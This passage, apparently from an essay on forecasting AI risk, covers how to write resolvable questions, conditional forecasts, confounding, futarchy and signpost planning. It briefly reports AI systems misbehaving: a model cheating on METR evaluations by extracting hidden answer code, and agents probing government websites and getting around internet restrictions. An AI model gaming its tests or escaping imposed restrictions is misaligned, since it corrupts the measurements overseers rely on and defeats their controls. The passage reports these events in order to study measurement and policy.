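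### From an idea to a written question

A resolvable question needs a source that decides the answer, a start and end date, a threshold, and rules for awkward cases. A fuller version of the restriction question might read:

> Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030 (UTC), will a developer that is legally required to undergo annual independent audits delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model for at least 30 days and publicly name a finding from such an audit as a reason?

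The source is the developer's published statement. The question starts when the Illinois requirement begins, and its wording excludes delays caused by the voluntary audits in the White House accord. A "frontier model" can mean any model that the developer's published safety plan covers, which is easier to check than the model's training compute.

The instructions that Bosse and colleagues gave their AI system for writing forecasting questions also work as a checklist for people. Every important term needs a definition, and the source must be certain to exist on the day the question resolves, which rules out a one-off report that somebody might publish. If an event such as "war" is too vague to define, the writer can ask about a concrete part of it, such as whether more than ten missiles are fired within 24 hours. A person should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes.

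Even careful rules sometimes give the wrong answer, so it helps to list the likely cases in advance.

| What happens | Answer under the rules | Did an audit really hold a model back? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer blames an audit for a delay that a chip shortage would have caused anyway | Yes | No |
| A developer withdraws an old model it was about to retire and cites an audit | Yes | No |
| An audit finding delays a release, but the developer says only that it needs "more testing" | No | Yes |
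| An audit finding leads a developer to withhold a model for three weeks | No | Yes |

The first two are false positives and the last two are false negatives. Some are worth fixing, for example by excluding models the developer had already planned to retire. Others, like the case of the silent developer, will remain unless the writer accepts leaks as evidence, which would create new disputes.

These errors make the answer weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question resolves yes 10 per cent of the time when no audit has actually held a model back, and resolves no 20 per cent of the time when one has. The chance of a yes is 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.415 if the audit claim is true, and 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 2.25 to 1.73, so a yes raises the probability of the claim from 0.40 to 0.54 instead of 0.60.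 The question's POM on the claim falls from 5.3 to 2.5 per cent. Nobody would notice this loss from the forecasts, because the overall chance of a yes only changes from 0.30 to 0.31.

### What one question kept and lost

The Forecasting Research Institute's question writers used a template to turn interview ideas into questions. According to McCaslin and colleagues, a writer first considered several versions of each question and compared them on five points:

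- how much of the most relevant content the version captured
- how efficiently it did so
- which events would produce a false positive or false negative
- how clear and practical it would be to resolve
- how much mental effort it would demand of forecasters

The writer and a reviewer then chose among the versions, and the interviewer made the final decision. The writers also adjusted thresholds and removed conditions that would have made the answer too predictable.

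The question about AI shutting many people out of voting, their savings or other basics, which the writers called "administrative disempowerment", shows what this process can change. The specialist's idea had also included significant harm and an inadequate response, such as "security theater". The final question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any one of the following within a country:

- keep at least 1 per cent of the population from their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5 per cent of GDP for as long
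- prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10 per cent of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5 per cent of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

The writers kept the idea of large-scale exclusion, made it measurable and gave real figures for comparison. In the United States, for example, criminal convictions bar about 2.5 per cent of the voting-age population from voting, so AI would have to exclude about twice that share.

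But the question leaves out the inadequate response. If a faulty system kept 6 per cent of citizens from voting and a court ordered a new election within weeks, the question would resolve yes, although the specialist might have found the quick correction reassuring. The internet condition covers restrictions on "parts or functions" of the internet, so AI age checks that keep children off social media could also count. A system that wrongly stopped welfare payments to 4 per cent of a population, however, would probably not count, because none of the five conditions mentions benefits.

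McCaslin rated how much the ideas for AI alignment questions, and the finished questions, differed from questions already on forecasting platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideas averaged 0.67 and the finished questions 0.71. The two scores matched for only about 40 per cent of the questions, and the averages were close because writing the questions added distinct content about as often as it removed it. McCaslin was the only rater and had also written some of the questions.

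A question that differs from existing ones is not always useful either. One specialist's idea was that someone would develop an AI system able to plan and to understand its strategic position, as Carlsmith had defined it. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90 per cent confident that such a system exists. It is easy to resolve and was unlike anything on the platforms, but the answer now depends partly on Carlsmith's own judgement and whether he states it.

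### Compute: an indicator that outsiders can no longer see

The same set contains a weak question about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. One of its two conditions is that the most expensive training run uses at least 6.4 × 10²⁷ computing operations by the end of 2030. The threshold comes from a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but the question includes no source for how much compute the run actually used.

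That mattered less when developers published more about their models. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the values the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, collects such estimates. But developers of closed models now keep most of the necessary details secret, and published training-compute estimates are lacking for the closed models of 2026.

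If nothing changes by 2030, one judge might answer no because nobody has shown that a run was large enough. Another might answer yes because the largest data centres could easily have handled a run that size, and a third might cancel the question.

One repair is to ask about something outsiders can still observe. Data centres are visible in satellite images and leave a trail of building and power permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first in September, at about 946 megawatts. A repaired question, with an illustrative threshold, could be:

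> Will Epoch AI's latest ranking as of 31 December 2028 (UTC) include an AI data centre with at least 3,000 megawatts of operational power capacity? The question is void if Epoch has published no ranking in the six months before that date.

Two judges would almost certainly agree on the answer to a question about a data centre, but they would learn less from it about training, because a company can use a data centre mainly to serve customers, or spread one training run across several smaller sites. Someone whose argument depends on the size of training runs would have to allow for both possibilities.

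### Policy: passage, application and enforcement

"Will the European Union have rules for high-risk AI in force by the end of 2026?" is a weak question because a law can be in force before anyone has to follow its main provisions. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Less than a week before that deadline, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). One judge could answer yes because the act is in force, and another could answer no because companies don't yet have to comply with the high-risk duties.

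New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the largest AI developers, has a similar gap between its stages. The governor signed it in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers had to start registering in November 2026, as WXXI News notes in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), so even "when do the duties begin?" has two possible answers. Enforcement comes later still, if at all. A question about that stage could be:

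> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC), will New York's attorney general announce a lawsuit, penalty or settlement against an AI developer for a violation of the RAISE Act other than failure to register?

A yes would show that the state is willing to enforce the law, but a no could mean that developers are complying or that the attorney general is ignoring violations. A second question, about whether developers have published the safety documents the law requires, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

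Which stage a question should ask about depends on the argument. In the audit chain, the sign for the first step was that a law still requires yearly outside audits at the end of 2030. A question about that sign could resolve yes after an EU-style postponement, even if no auditor had started work. Adding "and at least one developer has published a report from such an audit during 2030" would fix this.

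Question writers also need to be careful about official timetables. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced it would do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved no. They give no count, but the postponed EU duties suggest that even a date written into law is not certain.

### Lab behaviour: what companies announce and what they do

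In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Six months later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Someone relying only on the written policy would not have expected this pause.

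The events of that summer and autumn also show that a question like "Will a leading AI developer pause training for safety reasons in 2026?" is too vague. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was unclear whether this counted as pausing training or only part of it. In September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This could mean all training or only training in which models use tools.

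News agencies also gave different reasons for the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent triggered it by getting around internet restrictions on 20 September. If a question had required a particular cause, its judges could have disagreed about how to resolve it.

Questions about withheld models pose a similar problem. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November, about two months later, the company had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Question writers should specify whether releasing a successor ends the delay.

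For pauses, a repaired question could be:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC), will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI stop all training of its most capable model for at least 30 consecutive days, give safety or security as a reason in its own publication, and have an outside evaluator with access to its training records confirm the pause?

Without the last condition, the question would test only what the company said, but including it means that some real pauses will resolve as "no" because no evaluator had access. The less the writer trusts the companies' statements, the stronger the case for including it.

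Even outsiders with detailed access may not settle whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times). Cotra, who now works at METR, took the report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes both the estimate and her comment. A question about whether Anthropic crosses that threshold should specify whose reading counts, because if only a declaration by Anthropic counts, the company being tested also decides the answer.

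### When a measure runs out of range

A question with a named source, a date and a threshold can still fail if the source can no longer measure what the question is about. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

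Suppose someone had asked whether METR would report a time horizon above 40 hours for any model by 30 June 2026. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

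| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The question resolves no under the first method and yes under the other two. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

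Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long. The new set extends the range, but a question that specifies only "METR's time horizon" might now have different answers on the old and new tasks.

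Other tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but Live Science reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the test's neutral software. The choice between a benchmark and real work matters too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

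A question writer can prevent some of these disputes by specifying the version of the test, the success rate, the software and how cheating will be treated. The threshold should be well within the range the test can measure. The writer should also state how the question will resolve if the testers replace the test or call its results unreliable.

Cancelling a question because models have outgrown its test is fair to forecasters, but it can bias the evidence. Models are most likely to outgrow a test when they are improving quickly, so the cancelled questions would tend to be ones that would have resolved yes. Anyone who looked only at the resolved questions would then underestimate AI progress. It is better to name a second measure in advance and cancel only if that fails too.

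### AI systems that write questions

AI systems can now do much of this checking. Bosse and colleagues' system generated 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other AI agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it, and the system kept only 1,499.

To measure the errors, an expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. Three should have been cancelled, two of them because the named sources never published the necessary data. The researchers estimate that 3.9 per cent of all the questions had to be cancelled, compared with about 8 per cent historically on Metaculus. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Its questions also ran for less than three months, which gave the sources little time to disappear or change.

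Another group of AI agents resolved the questions and made four mistakes in the sample of 100, for an estimated error rate of 4.9 per cent. They missed two of the three questions that should have been cancelled. They also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, because a lack of search results proves little. Resolving the restriction question as no would be similarly difficult, because somebody would have to check every audited developer's statements over three years.

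*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a later system that starts with research papers. The system has 13 stages and reduced more than 300 draft questions, drawn from six sources, to 16. One agent scores whether ten independent readers would agree on the outcome, and rejects questions that score below 60 out of 100. Another looks for edge cases and loopholes, and a third rewrites or discards the questions that fail. A full run costs about $15 to $30. Nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts are, because the questions don't resolve until late 2027, and Hillebrandt reports no error rate for the questions' wording.

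Both systems prefer questions with uncertain answers, but an uncertain answer may have no bearing on a strategic claim. Hillebrandt's also scores questions on their importance and on how little others have studied the subject. Neither measures how much a yes or a no would change anyone's probability for a claim like the audit claim. There is also some reason to doubt that AI systems are ready to choose what to measure. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. For now, it is safer for people to choose the events that would change their minds, and for AI systems to look for sources, gaps and loopholes in the wording.

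## Eliciting conditional forecasts and telling correlation from cause

Once the restriction question has clear rules, forecasters can estimate how likely a yes is. To use the answer as evidence about U, they also have to estimate how likely U would be given a yes. These conditional forecasts are easy to collect, but people often misread them as estimates of what a policy would achieve.

### Pairs, refunds and surveys

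Metaculus collects conditional forecasts in pairs. One question, the *parent*, must have a yes-or-no answer. Forecasters answer a second question, the *child*, twice, once supposing that the parent resolves yes and once supposing that it resolves no. The child's answer can be yes or no, a number, or a date. A series that opened in August 2024 uses this format for four of the indicators from McCaslin and colleagues' interviews. Forecasters estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100, the probability of each indicator, and the probability of extinction with and without each indicator.

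Betting markets get conditional forecasts by refunding bets when the condition isn't met. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). One person bets $9 that carbon emissions will rise, and another bets $1 that they will fall. The bets count only if a certain climate treaty becomes law; otherwise, both people get their money back. If many people bet and the odds settle at 9 to 1, the market's forecast is a 90 per cent chance that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law.

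In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson gets the same information from ordinary bets. Suppose one contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another costs 6 cents and pays $1 if it moves troops and a war follows. The prices imply that the probability of war, if the troops move, is 6 / 20, or 30 per cent.

Neither kind of market suits U itself. A bet on U would lock up traders' money until 2045, and few people would expect to be able to use their winnings after a catastrophe of that size. Surveys avoid these problems by asking directly for P(U), P(c) and P(U given c), but respondents have no financial reason to think hard.

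### Answers that contradict each other

The probability of U includes every case in which c happens and U follows, so it can't be lower than the probability of those cases:

P(U) ≥ P(U given c) × P(c)

People easily break this rule when they answer the questions separately. Suppose someone gives U a probability of 1 per cent, gives the accident question a 5 per cent chance of a yes, and says a yes would raise the probability of U to 30 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent by 30 per cent gives 1.5 per cent, which is more than the 1 per cent they gave U overall.

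At least one answer has to change, but the rule doesn't determine which. They could raise P(U) to at least 1.5 per cent, lower the chance of an accident to 3.3 per cent or less, or lower the 30 per cent to 20 or less. Moving an answer only to its limit would imply that U is impossible without an accident first, which few people believe. It is better to ask them how likely U would be if no such accident happened. If they say 0.5 per cent and keep their answers of 5 and 30 per cent, P(U) should be 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 2 per cent. If that seems too high, they probably overstated the 30 per cent.

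Forecasters who answer for both branches can also contradict themselves by giving a P(U) that falls outside the range of their two conditional forecasts. P(U) is a weighted average of the two, so it has to lie between them. For example, forecasts of 10 per cent after a yes and 9 per cent after a no are inconsistent with 8 per cent overall. On a public platform, the crowd's figures can conflict like this even if every forecaster is consistent, because different people may answer different questions.

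### Small numbers, quick answers and combinations

Small errors in small probabilities can make a forecaster's answers inconsistent. The superforecaster who would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1 to 10 per cent if AI shut many people out of basic activities gave that event a 0.5 per cent chance. If they had said 2 per cent, their answers would have implied a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction from this route alone, twice their stated total. Few people have had much practice distinguishing 0.5 per cent from 2 per cent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds where they can practise with probabilities below 1 per cent. Questionnaires also need to accept answers between 0 and 1 per cent, or this superforecaster would have to misstate their view.

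Answering quickly can also add rounding error. In the earlier example, someone lowered their estimate of U from 8 to 6 per cent after a yes to the restriction question, which gave the question a POM of 0.44 per cent. If the same person hurries and rounds to the nearest five points, the 8 becomes 10 and the 6 becomes 5. The POM is then 2.1 per cent, so rounding alone makes the question look nearly five times as informative. This may be one reason the ratings superforecasters gave in about a minute predicted their later, slower ratings so poorly.

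Combining indicators takes much more work. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, which require 32 numbers from each forecaster, and ten questions would have 1,024 combinations. The Metaculus series avoids this problem by asking about one indicator at a time, so it doesn't show what forecasters would think if two indicators turned out badly.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is quicker but assumes that the questions don't overlap. Suppose a yes to a second question about audits has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the same as a yes to the restriction question. If the two questions are unrelated apart from their link to the audit claim, two yeses raise the claim's probability from 0.40 to 0.77. If a yes to the first almost guarantees a yes to the second, the probability stays close to 0.60. A reasonable compromise is to ask about every combination of answers to the two or three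 questions that overlap most, and multiply for the rest.

### When dangerous worlds adopt more audits

An indicator only needs to correlate with the claim it tests. If developers are more likely to withdraw models because of audits when the audit claim is true, a withdrawal is evidence for the claim, even if the withdrawal itself does not make the world safer. But a forecast of a policy's effect has to be about what the policy causes, and the gap between P(U given audits) and P(U given no audits) may have little to do with the effect of the audits.

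A separate invented example uses different numbers from the audit claim. Half of all possible worlds are alarming, meaning that AI is visibly dangerous, and lawmakers in those worlds are more likely to require audits. Audits reduce the risk by a quarter in every world.

| | Alarming worlds | Other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that lawmakers require audits | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without audits | 12% | 4% |
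| Risk of catastrophe with audits | 9% | 3% |

Of a hundred worlds, 40 alarming ones and 10 others have audits. So four-fifths of the worlds with audits are alarming, compared with only one-fifth of the worlds without them. A forecaster who knew all this would answer:

P(U given audits) = 0.80 × 9% + 0.20 × 3% = 7.8%

P(U given no audits) = 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4% = 5.6%

Both forecasts are correct, but they make audits look harmful when audits actually lower the risk. The average risk would be 6 per cent if all hundred worlds had audits and 8 per cent if none did. Statisticians call this *confounding* because another factor, here the level of danger, affects both the policy and the outcome.

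Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If careful governments both adopt audits and manage AI well in other ways, they might adopt audits in 20 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 80 per cent of the rest. The forecasts would then be 4.2 per cent with audits and 10.4 per cent without, so audits would appear to remove 60 per cent of the risk instead of a quarter. If the adoption rates were instead about 64 per cent in the dangerous worlds and 36 per cent in the rest, both forecasts would be about 6.9 per cent and audits would seem to do nothing. Neither the median AI sceptic nor the median concerned specialist would have changed their estimate of the risk after a law requiring tests. This could be because they believed testing is useless or because confounding cancelled its expected benefit, and their conditional forecasts can't show which.

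*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes the same problem in forecasts about mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe.

### The dispute over decision markets

Hanson has argued since 1999 that conditional markets can guide decisions. For example, a company's board could compare the share price traders expect if it dismisses the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. He calls the use of such markets in government *futarchy*.

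Dynomight objects that traders bet on what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. In 2022 an online market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an implied 5.4 per cent if it didn't. Dynomight thought most people would correctly read this difference as a warning about escalation. But declaring the zone would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were unusually aggressive and likely to take other risks.

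In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight argues that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision and no leader's hidden motives are involved. The essay gives an example with two coins. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance that it always lands tails.

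Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B because a refund removes most of the risk of being wrong. If people discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get a refund, but if they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise and buyers will win.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, traders had bid B far above A until then, but prices were sensible by the close.

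Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts can't fix the problem as long as the market refunds bets below some price. Two people can agree about everything that could happen if the bet stands, but disagree about what would have happened if the organiser had gone ahead in the cases that end in a refund. They then have different views of how good the option is but expect the same winnings from any given bet, so no payout rule can make their bids reveal the difference.

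Hanson agrees that both the experiment and a harder version of it would produce misleading prices. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he traces the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices but before someone decides. To avoid this, he advises announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible moment.

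Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the bias leads a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. Hanson designed the example as a worst case, and says the problem is rare across the other cases he calculated.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes that this confounding is rare. Suppose a market determines whether a half-billion-dollar bronze bull is built in Times Square, which would slightly harm the economy. If traders believe that only a confident market would approve such a waste, they will treat approval as a sign of good times and pay more for contracts that depend on it, which makes approval more likely. The confounding comes from the traders' own expectations, so no amount of inside information removes it.

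This shows what could happen but doesn't tell us how often it does. The real-world evidence is an experiment at Ford, where employees bet on which car features would interest customers if the company tested them. The market overpriced the less popular features, perhaps because traders thought Ford would only test a feature with some merit. But Ford didn't show some of those features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them, so the overpricing may have other explanations.

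For AI policy, both sides' arguments imply that people should not read a gap between two conditional forecasts of a law as the law's effect, at least while legislators decide as they do now. Hanson's defence works best when prices lead directly to a decision, or when the people deciding have already shared what they know. Legislators vote on audit laws months or years after a forecast, using whatever has come to light since, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

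### Randomising, waiting for information and asking directly

The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and decides however they like, using the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets stand and the organiser decides by coin toss. Bets pay out only when the decision is random, so traders have no reason to think about what the decision reveals.

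*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* recommends randomising only one decision in a thousand. Traders would then almost never win, so the stakes would have to be a thousand times higher. One commenter suggests running a thousand markets and letting the bets stand in only one, chosen at random, so that the same money could support them all. A low rate of randomisation also makes manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic* gives the example of a contractor that bids up its own price to win a government contract. If officials randomise 1 per cent of decisions and otherwise follow the higher price 80 per cent of the time, the contractor loses its bets only once in 200 decisions, so it could afford to risk about 160 times the contract's value.

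Countries are unlikely to adopt audit laws at random, but a regulator could randomly choose which developers get a more thorough audit each year. Forecasters could predict how many faults the two kinds of audit would uncover. This would test part of the argument for audits, though the results would be noisy because there are only a few large developers.

A second remedy is to make forecasts conditional on what decision-makers will know. For example, forecasters could consider alarming worlds and other worlds separately. In the invented example, audits then correctly appear to reduce the risk, from 12 to 9 per cent in alarming worlds and from 4 to 3 per cent in the others. But forecasters would need a measurable definition of "alarming", and they would have to account for everything else that affects both the law and the risk. Dynomight lists this as a possible fix but dislikes it, because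 the same approach often fails in observational studies.

The blogger Scott Alexander proposes another version in *Mantic Monday* (2026). One set of markets forecasts economic growth under each party, and a second set predicts what those forecasts will be on the day before the election. By then, traders will know about any oil discovery or recession that might affect both the vote and the economy. In his example, ordinary conditional markets estimate one party's advantage at 1.4 percentage points of growth, while the second set gives the correct 3 points.

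The same approach would work for the audit example. Just before the vote, forecasters would know whether they lived in an alarming world. If they did, they would estimate 9 per cent with audits and 12 without; if they didn't, 3 and 4. Averaging over the two kinds of world gives the true figures of 6 and 8. Alexander admits that the approach fails if voters act on something the traders don't know. For example, legislators might have seen a confidential report on a model's abilities.

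The most direct remedy is to ask forecasters about the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues ask for the probability of an outcome as things stand, and then for its probability if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same at first. Forecasters then don't have to consider why a government would adopt the policy or how the world might change beforehand.

A baseline of "as things stand" includes the chance that lawmakers adopt the policy anyway. In the invented example, half of all worlds eventually have audits, so the overall risk is 6.7 per cent. Imposing audits everywhere lowers it to 6 per cent, a reduction of about a tenth. Compared with no audits at all, the reduction is a quarter. The audit claim is about the second comparison, so forecasters should estimate the risk with and without the legal requirement. An imposed law may also differ from one that wins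 a vote, because audits introduced without political support might be laxly enforced, which would weaken three steps of the audit chain.

### Rewarding agreement with another skilled group

Forecasts of a cause's effect can't be scored against what happens, because nobody will ever observe the world both with and without that cause. Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. The forecasts can be scored as soon as both teams have answered.

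If forecasters are scored on how well they predict another team's answer, and they expect that team to research the question carefully and reach a sensible answer, the best way to predict it is to do the same research themselves. However, everyone could also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. Suppose three people win a prize if they all give the same number for how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero, or all repeat a figure from a quick search. But if they know that at least one of them will always research the question properly, the others can match that person only by doing the same. This is why the method uses forecasters with strong records.

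Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasts, and another that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people.

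People rewarded for accuracy and people rewarded for matching a skilled panel were about equally accurate. Their median scores were −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the control group, where scores are relative to the control group's average and lower is better. When the researchers scored whole ranges of forecasts instead of single best guesses, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that trying to match the panel makes people about as careful as trying to be right, at least on questions that resolve within a month.

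In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000.

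Although the teams agreed, their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, well below the actual number of about 379,000. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a stay-at-home order, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

Alexander points out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that the study's teams might agree simply because they found the same leading paper. Reciprocal scoring would reward them for that even if the paper was wrong. It also discourages people from using information that the other team may not have. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But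 skilled forecasters often read the same sources and make the same assumptions, so their chances of missing something are not independent.

Shared error is a particular worry with AI because superforecasters have badly underestimated its progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold medal it later won at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who thought the chance was 50 per cent, but knew what superforecasters tended to believe, would have earned more by reporting a figure close to 2.3 per cent.

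Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only 15 per cent. Asking forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's would at least reveal such differences. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend asking both questions whenever an outcome is many years away, and treating the reciprocal score as an imperfect substitute for accuracy.

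For the audit claim, the choice of teams could matter more than the scoring. A team of sceptics predicting one another's answers may settle on one estimate of what audits achieve, while a team of specialists worried about AI settles on another, and both would score well. Putting sceptics and specialists on both teams would prevent this, but a divided team's median can depend on how many members come from each camp. Publishing each camp's estimates separately, with the reasons for them, would be more informative.

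## Choosing signposts and deciding in advance what each would change

Suppose a foundation spends part of its budget on getting AI audits into law and making them stricter. It gives the audit claim a probability of 0.40 and has good forecasts on the restriction question. The forecasts are of little use until the foundation decides what it would do differently after a yes or a no. If it waits for the answer before deciding, it will probably find a reason to carry on as before.

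### Assumptions, signposts and two kinds of action

Around 1990, researchers at RAND were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, just as the end of the Cold War made it unreliable to extrapolate from trends. They developed a method that starts from what an organisation already assumes. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, give it five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
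2. Find the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. For each of these, define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which try to stop the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

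Before a picnic, for example, clearing a space indoors is a hedge against rain, but no shaping action is available.

The first step is worth writing down even when it seems obvious. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, links many unwelcome surprises to assumptions leaders had forgotten they were making. The foundation can take most of its list of assumptions from the audit chain.

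| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement stays in force | A committee of Congress approves a bill that would replace state audit laws with something weaker | Lobby for equivalent audits in the bill | Draft a voluntary audit contract that companies could sign |
| Auditors get access to internal records | Two years of audit reports list only published documents | Campaign for a legal right of access | Fund researchers who test models from outside |
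| Much of the danger comes from audited developers | A developer outside the American market releases one of the three most capable models | Help other countries write similar laws | Fund work on international agreements |

A signpost should be hard to misread and hard to fake. Misreading is the more common problem. In one future that the Army's planners imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues point out that UN intervention in one conflict, or even in three of the next four, would not establish this. Planners have to judge how many interventions would be enough, and they should do so before the first one.

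Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare it to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack that standing firm would have prevented. If the foundation publishes its voluntary contract too early, legislators may conclude that they don't need a law.

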